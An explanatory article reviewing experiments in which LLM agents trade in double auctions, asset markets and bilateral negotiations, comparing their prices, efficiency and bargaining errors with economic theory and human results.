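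Keppo and colleagues argue that why prices stay high matters little for policy because customers pay the same high price either way, but the reason does matter for choosing a remedy. Hiding rivals' prices makes sense if sellers use them to detect and punish price cuts. If sellers are only stuck at high prices, a competitor that experiments with lower ones may be enough to bring prices down, and it would have a good reason to enter because it would take most of the profit at first.

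## Whether LLM traders find the market-clearing price

In most of the markets described so far, sellers set prices and buyers can only accept them or stay away. On a stock exchange, buyers name prices too. Most exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which the standing bid is the highest price any buyer currently offers and the standing ask is the lowest price any seller currently wants. If the bid is 1.40 and the ask is 2.60, a buyer can raise the bid or buy at 2.60, and a seller can lower the ask or sell at 1.40. When a new bid reaches the ask, or a new ask reaches the bid, a trade happens at the price that was already standing.

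Theory predicts that trades will take place at the market-clearing price, where buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. But the traders can't calculate this price, because each knows only its own reservation price, so they have to find it by trading.

### Eleven buyers and eleven sellers

Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested the prediction by giving students cards with reservation prices. In his first market, the buyers' 11 cards ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, as did the sellers' 11 cards. Each participant could trade one unit per round for five rounds. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated this market with LLM agents.

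| Price | Units buyers want | Units sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 7 | 5 |
| 2.00 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.25 | 5 | 7 |
| 2.50 | 4 | 8 |

The predicted price is therefore 2.00, with six trades. Matching the buyer with the highest card to the seller with the lowest, then the next two, and so on, gives the maximum surplus. The gains are 2.50, 2.00, 1.50, 1.00, 0.50 and 0, which add up to 7.50. The sixth trade adds nothing because both cards are 2.00, so five trades can be enough for full efficiency.

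The total gain from trading depends on whether the buyers with high cards and the sellers with low ones are among those who trade, so more trades aren't always better. Smith points out that all 11 buyers could trade if each met the seller whose card showed the same number, but then nobody would gain anything.

### People found the price and the models mostly didn't

Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each of three models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 22 traders in a market used the same model and were prompted to maximise profit. This table shows the number of trades and the average price in each round.

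| Round | People | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 at 1.80 | 5.5 at 2.33 | 5.4 at 1.94 | 2.6 at 2.00 |
| 2 | 5 at 1.86 | 5.7 at 2.29 | 4.6 at 2.26 | 3.8 at 1.87 |
| 3 | 5 at 2.02 | 5.7 at 2.20 | 3.9 at 2.18 | 3.0 at 1.96 |
| 4 | 7 at 2.03 | 5.8 at 2.19 | 3.3 at 2.26 | 2.2 at 2.13 |
| 5 | 6 at 2.03 | 6.2 at 2.13 | 4.1 at 2.24 | 3.5 at 1.82 |

Prices can average near 2.00 even when some are far too high and others far too low. Smith therefore also measured dispersion, the typical distance of prices from 2.00 as a percentage of 2.00. The next table gives dispersion, then efficiency.

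| Round | People | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8, 67–100% | 27.6, 79% | 24.7, 83% | 20.1, 47% |
| 2 | 8.1, 67–100% | 18.2, 86% | 20.6, 70% | 22.1, 59% |
| 3 | 5.2, 67–100% | 12.6, 89% | 25.7, 66% | 18.6, 56% |
| 4 | 5.5, at most 93% | 13.6, 89% | 20.9, 58% | 18.8, 36% |
| 5 | 3.5, 100% | 11.7, 91% | 28.1, 72% | 15.6, 67% |

Smith didn't publish efficiency figures, but we can calculate some of them from his records. He counted how many people traded who should not have at a price of 2.00. In round 5 there were six trades and none of these people took part, so the right six buyers and six sellers traded and the group earned the full 7.50. In round 4, one buyer and one seller traded who should not have, which cost the group at least 0.50.

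By round 5, human prices were typically 7 cents away from the predicted price of 2.00. GPT-5.4 mini's prices were 23 cents away, and its markets were the only ones that improved steadily. The human figures come from a single group, but Smith also saw a strong tendency towards the predicted price in most of his other markets.

Surprisingly, the smallest model came closest to the market-clearing price. Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes, and with only two models from the same company, the difference could have many other causes.

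GPT-5.4 lost surplus partly because it traded so little. It averaged 2.2 trades in round 4, which would have limited its efficiency to 64% even if the best possible agents had traded. Its efficiency was only 36%, so the wrong agents must have traded in some markets, or some markets must have had hardly any trades. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 6.2 trades in round 5, more than it needed to capture the full surplus, but still lost 9% of it because some units went to buyers who valued them too little or came from sellers whose costs were too high.

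### Haggling over cents

With all three models, most new offers improved on the standing offer by one cent. Gemini traders completed trades when the gap between bid and ask was still about $0.50 on average, while GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared.

Struski and colleagues attribute the difference between working and stalled markets to this willingness to close the gap. It explains well why GPT-5.4 traded so little. But Gemini traders accepted the widest gaps and still made fewer trades than GPT-5.4 mini in every round, so something else must have limited their trading.

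The opening offers were odd as well. Once one side had made the first offer in a market, the first GPT-5.4 agent to respond from the other side almost always named its own reservation price, which would have left it with no profit. Nothing forced it to start so low, since it could have asked for more and come down later. (With GPT-5.4 mini, it was sometimes the side that opened that gave everything away.)

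Generous opening offers and one-cent steps can together block a market. Suppose a buyer opens with a bid of 0.80, and a seller with a cost of 1.25 asks 1.25. New asks must be lower than the standing one, so only the two sellers with lower costs can still make an offer, and the other eight have to wait. A buyer with a value of 3.25 could accept immediately and gain 2.00. If it bids 0.81 instead, it can save at most 0.44 and may lose the bargain to another buyer, but that risk is small if the other buyers use the same model and also hold out. The buyers may then take 45 one-cent steps to reach a price that most of them could have accepted at the start.

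GPT-5.4 mini made larger concessions as a buyer than as a seller. More than 90% of its sellers' price cuts were one cent, while nearly 40% of its buyers' increases were larger than $0.25. Its sellers mostly waited for the gap to close, but its buyers accepted gaps of about $0.25. Since the two sets of cards are mirror images, this difference must come from how the model responds to the two roles. The difference also fits the prices, which were above $2.00 in every round and so favored sellers.

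LLM traders may miss the competitive price even without coordinating, so Struski and colleagues warn against treating high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion. They think *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) treats them this way.

### How much the turn limit matters

Each round lasted at most 300 turns. In each turn, the software picked a random agent that hadn't yet traded and let it make an offer. The limit allows about 14 turns for each of the 22 agents, which isn't many when agents change their offers by a cent at a time. Closing the gap between 1.40 and 2.60 in one-cent steps takes 120 successful offers, and many turns pass without one. For instance, when the bid is 1.90 and the ask is 2.10, ten of the 22 agents can't improve on either price without risking a loss.

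A higher turn limit would therefore probably have produced more trades with GPT-5.4, as Struski and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that slowness is itself a failure, because a market loses surplus until it reaches equilibrium. That is fair if delay matters, but the 300-turn limit is arbitrary, and holding out is more reasonable for a trader that expects the round to continue.

The LLM traders had little warning of the deadline. Their prompt mentioned a cap on orders but not its size or how many turns remained, whereas Smith's students heard one or two calls for final offers before each round closed. From round 2 onwards, the LLM traders could have noticed when earlier rounds had stopped, because their log numbered the turns. GPT-5.4 either didn't notice or didn't act on it, since its number of trades did not rise steadily.

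An older experiment suggests that reminding agents before a round ends may help. Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, ran Smith's market with GPT-4 and ended a round only after three reminders had brought no new offers. The agents made six trades in four of the five rounds and five in the other. Jia and Yuan conclude that LLMs can't reach equilibrium, because price dispersion jumped from 4.2 to 20.0 in round 2 and stayed above 11 until round 5. But in round 5 dispersion fell to 2.7, lower than in Smith's human market, and the average price was 2.02. They report only one session and used different trading rules, so their results are weak evidence both for their conclusion and for the value of reminders.

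The turn limit can't fully explain the results of Struski and colleagues. GPT-5.4 mini made about as many trades as theory predicts and still lost surplus. A longer round also wouldn't have changed the prices of the trades that took place, which in Gemini's last round were typically 56 cents away from 2.00.

### Traders that choose at random

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran double auctions in which every trader was a program that made random offers. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* explains that the programs didn't learn from experience, and the only restriction was that they couldn't trade at a loss. Prices varied more than in human markets, but average prices and quantities came close to equilibrium, and the programs earned nearly 100% of the possible surplus.

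Smith's cards show why random offers can work so well. Suppose each buyer bids a random amount between zero and the price on its card, and each seller asks for a random amount between the price on its card and 4.00.

| Buyer's card | Seller's card | Chance that an offer is acceptable at 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 2.75 | 1.25 | 27% |
| 2.25 | 1.75 | 11% |
| 1.75 | 2.25 | 0% |

When agents make random offers, those with the most to gain are the most likely to make an offer the other side will accept. Random offers also change by large amounts, so a bid and an ask soon meet. A random buyer will accept a bargain without holding out for a lower price.

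Gode and Sunder's result suggests that market outcomes depend mostly on the rules of the auction and that traders need very little intelligence. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) distinguishes more carefully between outcomes that hold up even with simple traders and outcomes that depend on traders' intelligence. Efficiency seemed to belong to the first group, yet it fell to 36% with GPT-5.4. A market can evidently be less efficient with agents that guard their profit margins too carefully than with agents that have no strategy.

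This doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 is worse than chance in the market that Struski and colleagues used, because Gode and Sunder's programs could keep drawing new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* shows that when traders can't do this, a ban on losses isn't enough to make the market efficient. Running random traders with Smith's cards, the same rules and the same 300 turns would show how well chance does in that market, and would cost almost nothing.

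In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated another double auction, in which households sell electricity to each other. In the early rounds, LLM agents traded more electricity than random bidders or a standard learning algorithm, which first had to try out different prices. Over time, however, the LLM sellers pushed prices above the equilibrium, and prices were still not settling when the simulation ended.

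### Auctions without haggling

If one-cent steps are the problem, an auction that allows only one offer per trader should work better. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (*Who Should Know What?*, 2026) tested such an auction in 30 different markets with three buyers and three sellers each. All six traders submit a price at the same time. The software pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

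In one version, each trader knew its own reservation price and the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost. In another, traders also saw the exact values and costs. The table shows the efficiency of markets in which all six traders used the same model.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
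| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

With rankings only, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 97%, compared with 58 to 83% in Smith's market. The comparison is loose because the two markets differ in size and in what the traders know, but it suggests that the same model can trade efficiently when the rules don't allow haggling.

Exact information lowered efficiency for nine of the ten models that Erdogan and colleagues tested. With all ten models, sellers asked for prices further above their costs when they could see buyers' values, and with nine, buyers bid further below their own values. For example, a buyer with a value of 90 and a seller with a cost of 30 can share a gain of 60, but if the seller asks 70 and the buyer bids 50, they don't trade and neither gains anything. Almost all the losses came from failed trades like this, because the auction still paired the right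 buyers and sellers.

Theory allows such failures. When this buyer and seller are alone in the market, any price between 30 and 90 is an equilibrium if both name it, but they have no way of knowing which price to choose.

### Asset markets, where people do worse

In markets for assets such as shares, human traders often miss the predicted price. A share pays dividends and can be resold, so people who expect its price to rise further may pay far more than it is worth.

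In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used an asset that paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period, while cash earned 5% interest. At a price of 14, the asset and cash earned the same average return, since 5% of 14 is 0.70. The experimenters bought the asset back for 14 after 30 periods, so its fundamental value was 14 in every period.

The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, calculated from the published squared errors. The human figure is for the average price across 19 markets.

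| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

Henning and colleagues conclude that LLMs generally trade like textbook investors, but in their data Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash, and prices kept rising with GPT-3.5.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models and found much larger differences. Their agents don't trade. Six of them forecast the next period's price, and the software calculates the current price from the average forecast:

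price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is (60 + 3) / 1.05 = 60, the fundamental value, where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 500, the price is 479, so high expectations are largely self-fulfilling. Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They compare the models with six human markets from a 2008 experiment.

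| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 919 |
| o3-mini | all | 913 |
| o3 | all | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4o mini | none | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 60 |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, and only three stayed at or very near 60. Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent bubbles, since Qwen3-14B produced them only when its reasoning mode was on. Saxena and colleagues suspect that models of middling ability are the most prone to bubbles because they can extrapolate a trend but don't work out the fundamental value.

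This may also explain why a model can do well in an asset market and badly in Smith's. In the asset market, an agent can calculate the asset's value of 60 from its instructions by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 0.05. No trader in Smith's market has the information to calculate the market-clearing price of 2.00, so skill at arithmetic helps much less. Some models may not have needed the arithmetic. When Saxena and colleagues showed them the instructions, several of the more advanced models recognised the 2008 experiment, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the price formula, which its prompt didn't contain.

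Calculating the fundamental value correctly doesn't help an agent much if the other agents ignore that value. When five agents forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is 409, and the sixth agent earns nothing for that period because forecasts pay only if they are within 7 of the price. Saxena and colleagues put Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini in separate markets, each with five Qwen3-14B agents, and both models abandoned the fundamental value. Gemini tried to predict what the others would forecast and earned 536 per period out of a possible 1,300, while GPT-5 mini blended its calculation with the trend for a while and earned 320. Gemini's better forecasts also made the bubbles rise and burst faster.

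In another 50 markets, each of the six agents used a different model. About half of these markets had a bubble, sometimes after 25 calm periods, although only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves.

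## Bargaining between one buyer and one seller

When one buyer faces one seller, neither has a rival, so competition can't set the price. If the buyer values a product at 10 and it costs the seller 2, both gain at any price between these two reservation prices. Bargaining theory narrows this range to a single price by assuming that the gains from a deal shrink the longer it is delayed.

### Patience and the price

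In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two sides take turns making offers until one accepts. Write *b* for what a unit of profit in the next round is worth to the buyer now, and *s* for what it is worth to the seller. Whoever makes an offer must leave the other side as much as it could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. If the buyer's share of the surplus when it proposes is X, and the seller's share when it proposes is Y, then

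1 − X = *s* × Y and 1 − Y = *b* × X,

which gives

X = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *b* × *s*).

Suppose the buyer is patient (*b* = 0.9), the seller is in a hurry (*s* = 0.4), and the surplus is 8. The buyer then gets 0.6 / 0.64, or about 94%, of the surplus by offering a price of 2.50, which leaves 7.50 for the buyer and 0.50 for the seller. The seller could refuse and earn 1.25 by asking for 3.25 in the next round, but that is worth only 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.50 today. If the seller were equally patient (*s* = 0.9), the buyer would keep 53% and pay 5.79.

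The theory therefore predicts that the two sides agree at once, that the more patient side gets more, and that making the first offer is an advantage.

### When reservation prices are private

In Rubinstein's model, the buyer and seller know each other's reservation prices. Suppose instead that the seller, whose cost is 2, knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be 4 or 10, and can make one final offer. Asking for 4 earns the seller a certain profit of 2, while asking for 10 earns a profit of 8 half of the time, or 4 on average. The seller therefore asks for 10, and half of the time loses a sale that would have created a surplus of 2.

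In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that changing the rules can't fully solve this problem. When the buyer's value and the seller's cost can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, no set of rules always leads self-interested traders to the efficient outcome if both are free to stay out and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, if the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, even the best rules miss every trade that would gain less than 25 and realise 84% of the possible surplus.

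*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest LLM agents miss some profitable deals. The theorem doesn't show why a particular deal failed, because an agent can also miss one by mistake. Agents that don't exploit their private information could even do better than is possible for self-interested traders under the theorem.

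### A supply contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu (2026) tested costly delay and private information together in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. Only the buyer knows which average applies, and the seller considers both equally likely. The two sides bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

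An extra unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above one half, so the best quantity equals average demand. Ordering 80 units when demand is high creates a surplus of about 2,160, and ordering 40 when it is low creates about 960.

Liang and Xu tested nine models in three tiers:

| Tier | OpenAI | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max |
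| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-14B |

In the main experiment, each model bargained against itself. Liang and Xu varied the demand, who made the first offer, and how patient each side was. This gave 16 conditions with 15 negotiations each per model, or 2,160 negotiations across all models. Additional experiments brought the total to 9,840. The prompts gave both agents the prices, the probabilities and both sides' patience, but no strategy.

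The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends Nash equilibrium to private information by requiring each side to draw correct conclusions from the other's offers. In this equilibrium, the two sides agree in round 1 if the buyer opens. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round 2. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

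| | Agreement | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96% |
| All nine models | 99% | 2.98 | 95% | 66% |
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 99% | 65% |
| Mid-tier | 100% | 2.93 | 96% | 68% |
| Baseline | 97% | 2.75 | 91% | 65% |

The agents nearly always reached a deal, usually for a sensible quantity, but took more than twice as long as predicted. The last column shows each side's profit multiplied by its patience once for every round after the first. Flagship models lose their lead in this column because they bargained longest. Qwen3-Max fell from 99% to 51%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, came first with 79%.

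The drop to 66% depends on how high Liang and Xu set the cost of delay. Efficiency was 75% when both sides had a patience of 0.9 and 61% when the buyer's was 0.4. Liang and Xu treat the 66% figure as a stress test, because two LLM agents can exchange offers in seconds and a real firm might lose almost nothing by waiting two more rounds. The result still shows that the agents responded only a little to a cost their instructions had spelled out. They took 3.4 rounds when both sides were patient, 2.6 when the buyer was in a great hurry, and 4.0 when the prompt left out the cost of delay.

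Liang and Xu attribute the delay to the sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units. That is about halfway between the right quantities for the two kinds of buyer, 80 and 40, and suits neither. But negotiations took just as long when the buyer opened, even though buyers' opening offers were close to the right quantities, averaging 78 and 42 units. Those agents must have spent most of the extra rounds haggling over the payment.

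### Did patience and private information matter as predicted?

More patient agents got a larger share of the surplus, as theory predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. When the buyer's patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, LLM buyers got 71% of the surplus, compared with a predicted 91%. When the values were reversed, they got 40%, compared with a predicted 13%. The buyers' share therefore changed by about 31 percentage points instead of 78, and both splits were closer to equal than predicted.

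Making the first offer hardly helped buyers. They got 54% when they made it and 53% when they didn't, while Rubinstein's formula gives an average difference of 8 percentage points for the same four combinations of patience.

Private information matters because a buyer with high demand may want to pretend that its demand is low. If it orders only 40 units, it sells practically all of them for 2,400, while a low-demand buyer with the same order sells about 36 for 2,160. If both pay the seller the same amount, the high-demand buyer earns about 240 more, but it gives up the larger surplus from 80 units. With the costs in this experiment, and if the buyer gets the same share of the surplus under either contract, pretending is profitable only when that share is below about 20%. Pretending should therefore be most common when the buyer is impatient.

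Liang and Xu classified the agents' strategies from their written reasoning. Buyers with low demand tried to signal it 65% of the time, and buyers with high demand pretended to have low demand 14% of the time, so the agents seem to have understood the basic incentives. But buyers pretended least often when they were most impatient, the opposite of the prediction.

The choice of model also affected the division, although in theory it shouldn't when both sides follow the equilibrium. The benchmark gives buyers about 45% on average across all conditions. When two copies of the same model negotiated, buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The most extreme result was with Qwen3-Max, where the buyer got 91%.

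That result reflects Qwen3-Max's performance as a seller more than as a buyer. It kept 21% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 3 Pro and 34% when selling to GPT-5.2. As a buyer, it got 61% from Gemini and 59% from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2, the stronger of the two OpenAI models, did better than GPT-5-mini in both roles. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% of the surplus from GPT-5.2, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% from GPT-5-mini.

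The four factors that Liang and Xu compared explain only 15% of the total variation in how agents divided the surplus, and patience accounts for 90% of that 15%. Even when patience was the same, the division varied a great deal from one negotiation to the next.

### Accepting a deal at a loss

A buyer that pays more than its reservation price, or a seller that accepts less than its own, would have done better to walk away. Some sellers post prices below cost to maximise the joint payoff, but the agents described here had instructions to refuse such deals.

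In the supply-chain experiment, at least one side agreed to a deal that lost it money in 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models, 0.6% between mid-tier models and none between flagships. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with 36%, and the buyer was usually the side that lost money.

The same model did far better in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its buyers exceeded their budget in only 0.4% of cases, and its sellers went below cost in 1.8%. That experiment's prompt stated the limit as a number, whereas a buyer in the supply-chain experiment has to calculate its limit from uncertain demand. If demand averages 40 units, for example, paying 2,200 for 40 units looks profitable because they would sell for 2,400. But demand is sometimes lower, so on average the buyer sells only 36 of them and loses about 40 on the deal. Most of the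 loss-making deals came from buyers who overestimated their revenue in this way.

Reasoning before answering also seems to help. The two worst models in the supply-chain experiment were the only ones that couldn't do this, but they were also the oldest, so Liang and Xu couldn't separate the two explanations. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison by testing the same models with reasoning turned off and on. In their market, one seller can send seven messages in total to three buyers and must not offer or accept a price below its cost. The table shows how often four models broke this rule in each setting.

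| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 38.3% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from 256 negotiations, so GPT-5.1's 0.4% is a single case.

How often a model accepts a loss also depends on its opponent. Bergemann and colleagues had five models (o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) bargain with each other and with themselves in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's value, so any deal would mean a loss for at least one of them. Buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of these cases, and sellers in 0 to 2.3%, depending on the model. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. A seller's average error rate can therefore understate how often it accepts a loss against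 a tough buyer.

The same toughness helped o3 when a profitable deal was possible. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than they did, reached a deal in 96% of cases and kept 77% of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it got the smallest share of the surplus and reached the fewest deals.

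Liang and Xu recommend that software check the profit on both sides before a deal becomes binding, so that a firm doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid losses. The check is simple when the limit is a fixed number, but for a contract like Liang and Xu's, the software would also need a reliable estimate of demand.

### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the models bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a reward for each result. The next table shows how often Qwen3-8B sold at a loss when no profitable deal was possible.

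| Stage | Buyer is GPT-4.1 | Buyer is o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| After imitation | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The reward explains why the second stage undid the first. A good deal earned the model up to 1 point for its share of the surplus, while walking away and selling at a loss both earned 0 for this part of the reward. The model had a reason to close deals but no direct reason to avoid selling at a loss. Qwen3-14B almost never sold at a loss at any stage, so a larger model may need the penalty less.

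Imitation training led the models to hold out for better terms, sometimes to their detriment. Against GPT-4.1, Qwen3-8B's share of the surplus as a seller rose from 33% to 61%. But Qwen3-14B's deal rate as a seller fell from 97% to 49%. Before training, it kept 39% of the surplus in the deals it made, or about 38% of all the surplus available. Afterwards, it kept at most 68% in the deals it made, or no more than about a third of all the surplus available. Reinforcement learning brought its deal rate back up to 99% and its share back down to 40%.

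Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a seller, with a reward of −1 for offering or accepting a price below cost. Its rate of such errors on products it hadn't seen before fell from 14.8% to zero within the first 12 of 72 training steps. The share of deals it closed rose from 36% to 83%, and its average profit per deal rose from 5% to 70% of the difference between the list price and its cost. GPT-5.1 with reasoning also never sold below cost or offered to, but it closed 68% of its deals and its average profit was only 18% of that difference.

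The contrast with Qwen3-8B suggests that the penalty works, though the two experiments also differ in model size and number of buyers. Liu and colleagues then tested their seller with five buyers whose budgets and opening offers followed different patterns. The seller still made no sales at a loss and kept 77% per deal, but it closed only 71% of its deals, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. All these buyers came from a single training run, so the seller has not been tested against other companies' models.

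### Do buyers with larger budgets pay more?

Zhu and colleagues had LLM agents negotiate over cars, electronics and houses. They tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all now old. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They told the buyer to get the lowest possible price within a budget that ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

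Buyers with larger budgets bargained less and paid more. They tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was within their budget. The average discount differed by almost nine points between the most and least successful budget levels.

Part of that gap is unavoidable. If a product retails for 100 and the buyer has 85, any deal within budget requires a discount of at least 15%, while a buyer with 100 can pay full price. Theory also predicts that a buyer who values a product more will usually pay more for it. If the seller's cost is 70 and the two sides split the surplus equally, a buyer with a reservation price of 100 pays 85, and one with a reservation price of 85 pays 77.50. So paying more with a larger budget is a mistake only if the user meant the budget as a spending limit rather than as what the product is worth to them.

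Some buyers made a clearer mistake by paying more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 didn't make this mistake, but the other four did.

The 2026 experiments by Bergemann, Liang, Liu and their colleagues don't compare the same product at different budgets, so they neither confirm nor refute the effect. The closest comparison comes from Bergemann and colleagues, who found that Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% of the surplus when its reservation price was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest. That doesn't look like richer buyers bargaining more weakly, but the higher reservation prices were mostly for more expensive products.

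### Trading for real people

In all these experiments, the agent's prompt includes the value of a deal or a way to calculate it. An agent that trades for a real person has to find out what that person wants.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents, each with a budget of $100, then haggled on Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

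Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but only the deals in one of them counted. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the assignment was random, the effect of the model is fairly easy to measure. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

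People didn't seem to notice the difference between the models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Instructions about how to bargain had no clear effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for those asking prices, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models because people chose their own instructions, and those who wanted hard bargaining may have differed in other ways.

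This doesn't contradict the strong effect of patience in the supply-chain experiment, because "negotiate hard" only describes a manner of bargaining, while a patience of 0.9 changes how much a later deal is worth to the agent. In that experiment, the other side's prompt also stated the agent's patience as a fact. A real seller could tell its agent to be patient, but the buyer would have no reason to believe a claim that it was.

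A lack of information about the owners caused a different kind of failure. One agent guessed its owner's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had, because nobody had told it that he owned one.

In a more controlled follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Participants also ranked ten books, which showed how well the agents understood them. For any two of these books, the agent agreed with its owner about which was better 61% of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would be right half the time.

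The agents traded well with the information they had, and most of the shortfall came from gaps in what they knew about their owners. Anthropic also reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. But a better negotiator can't make up for a poor interview, since it may negotiate well for a book its owner doesn't want.
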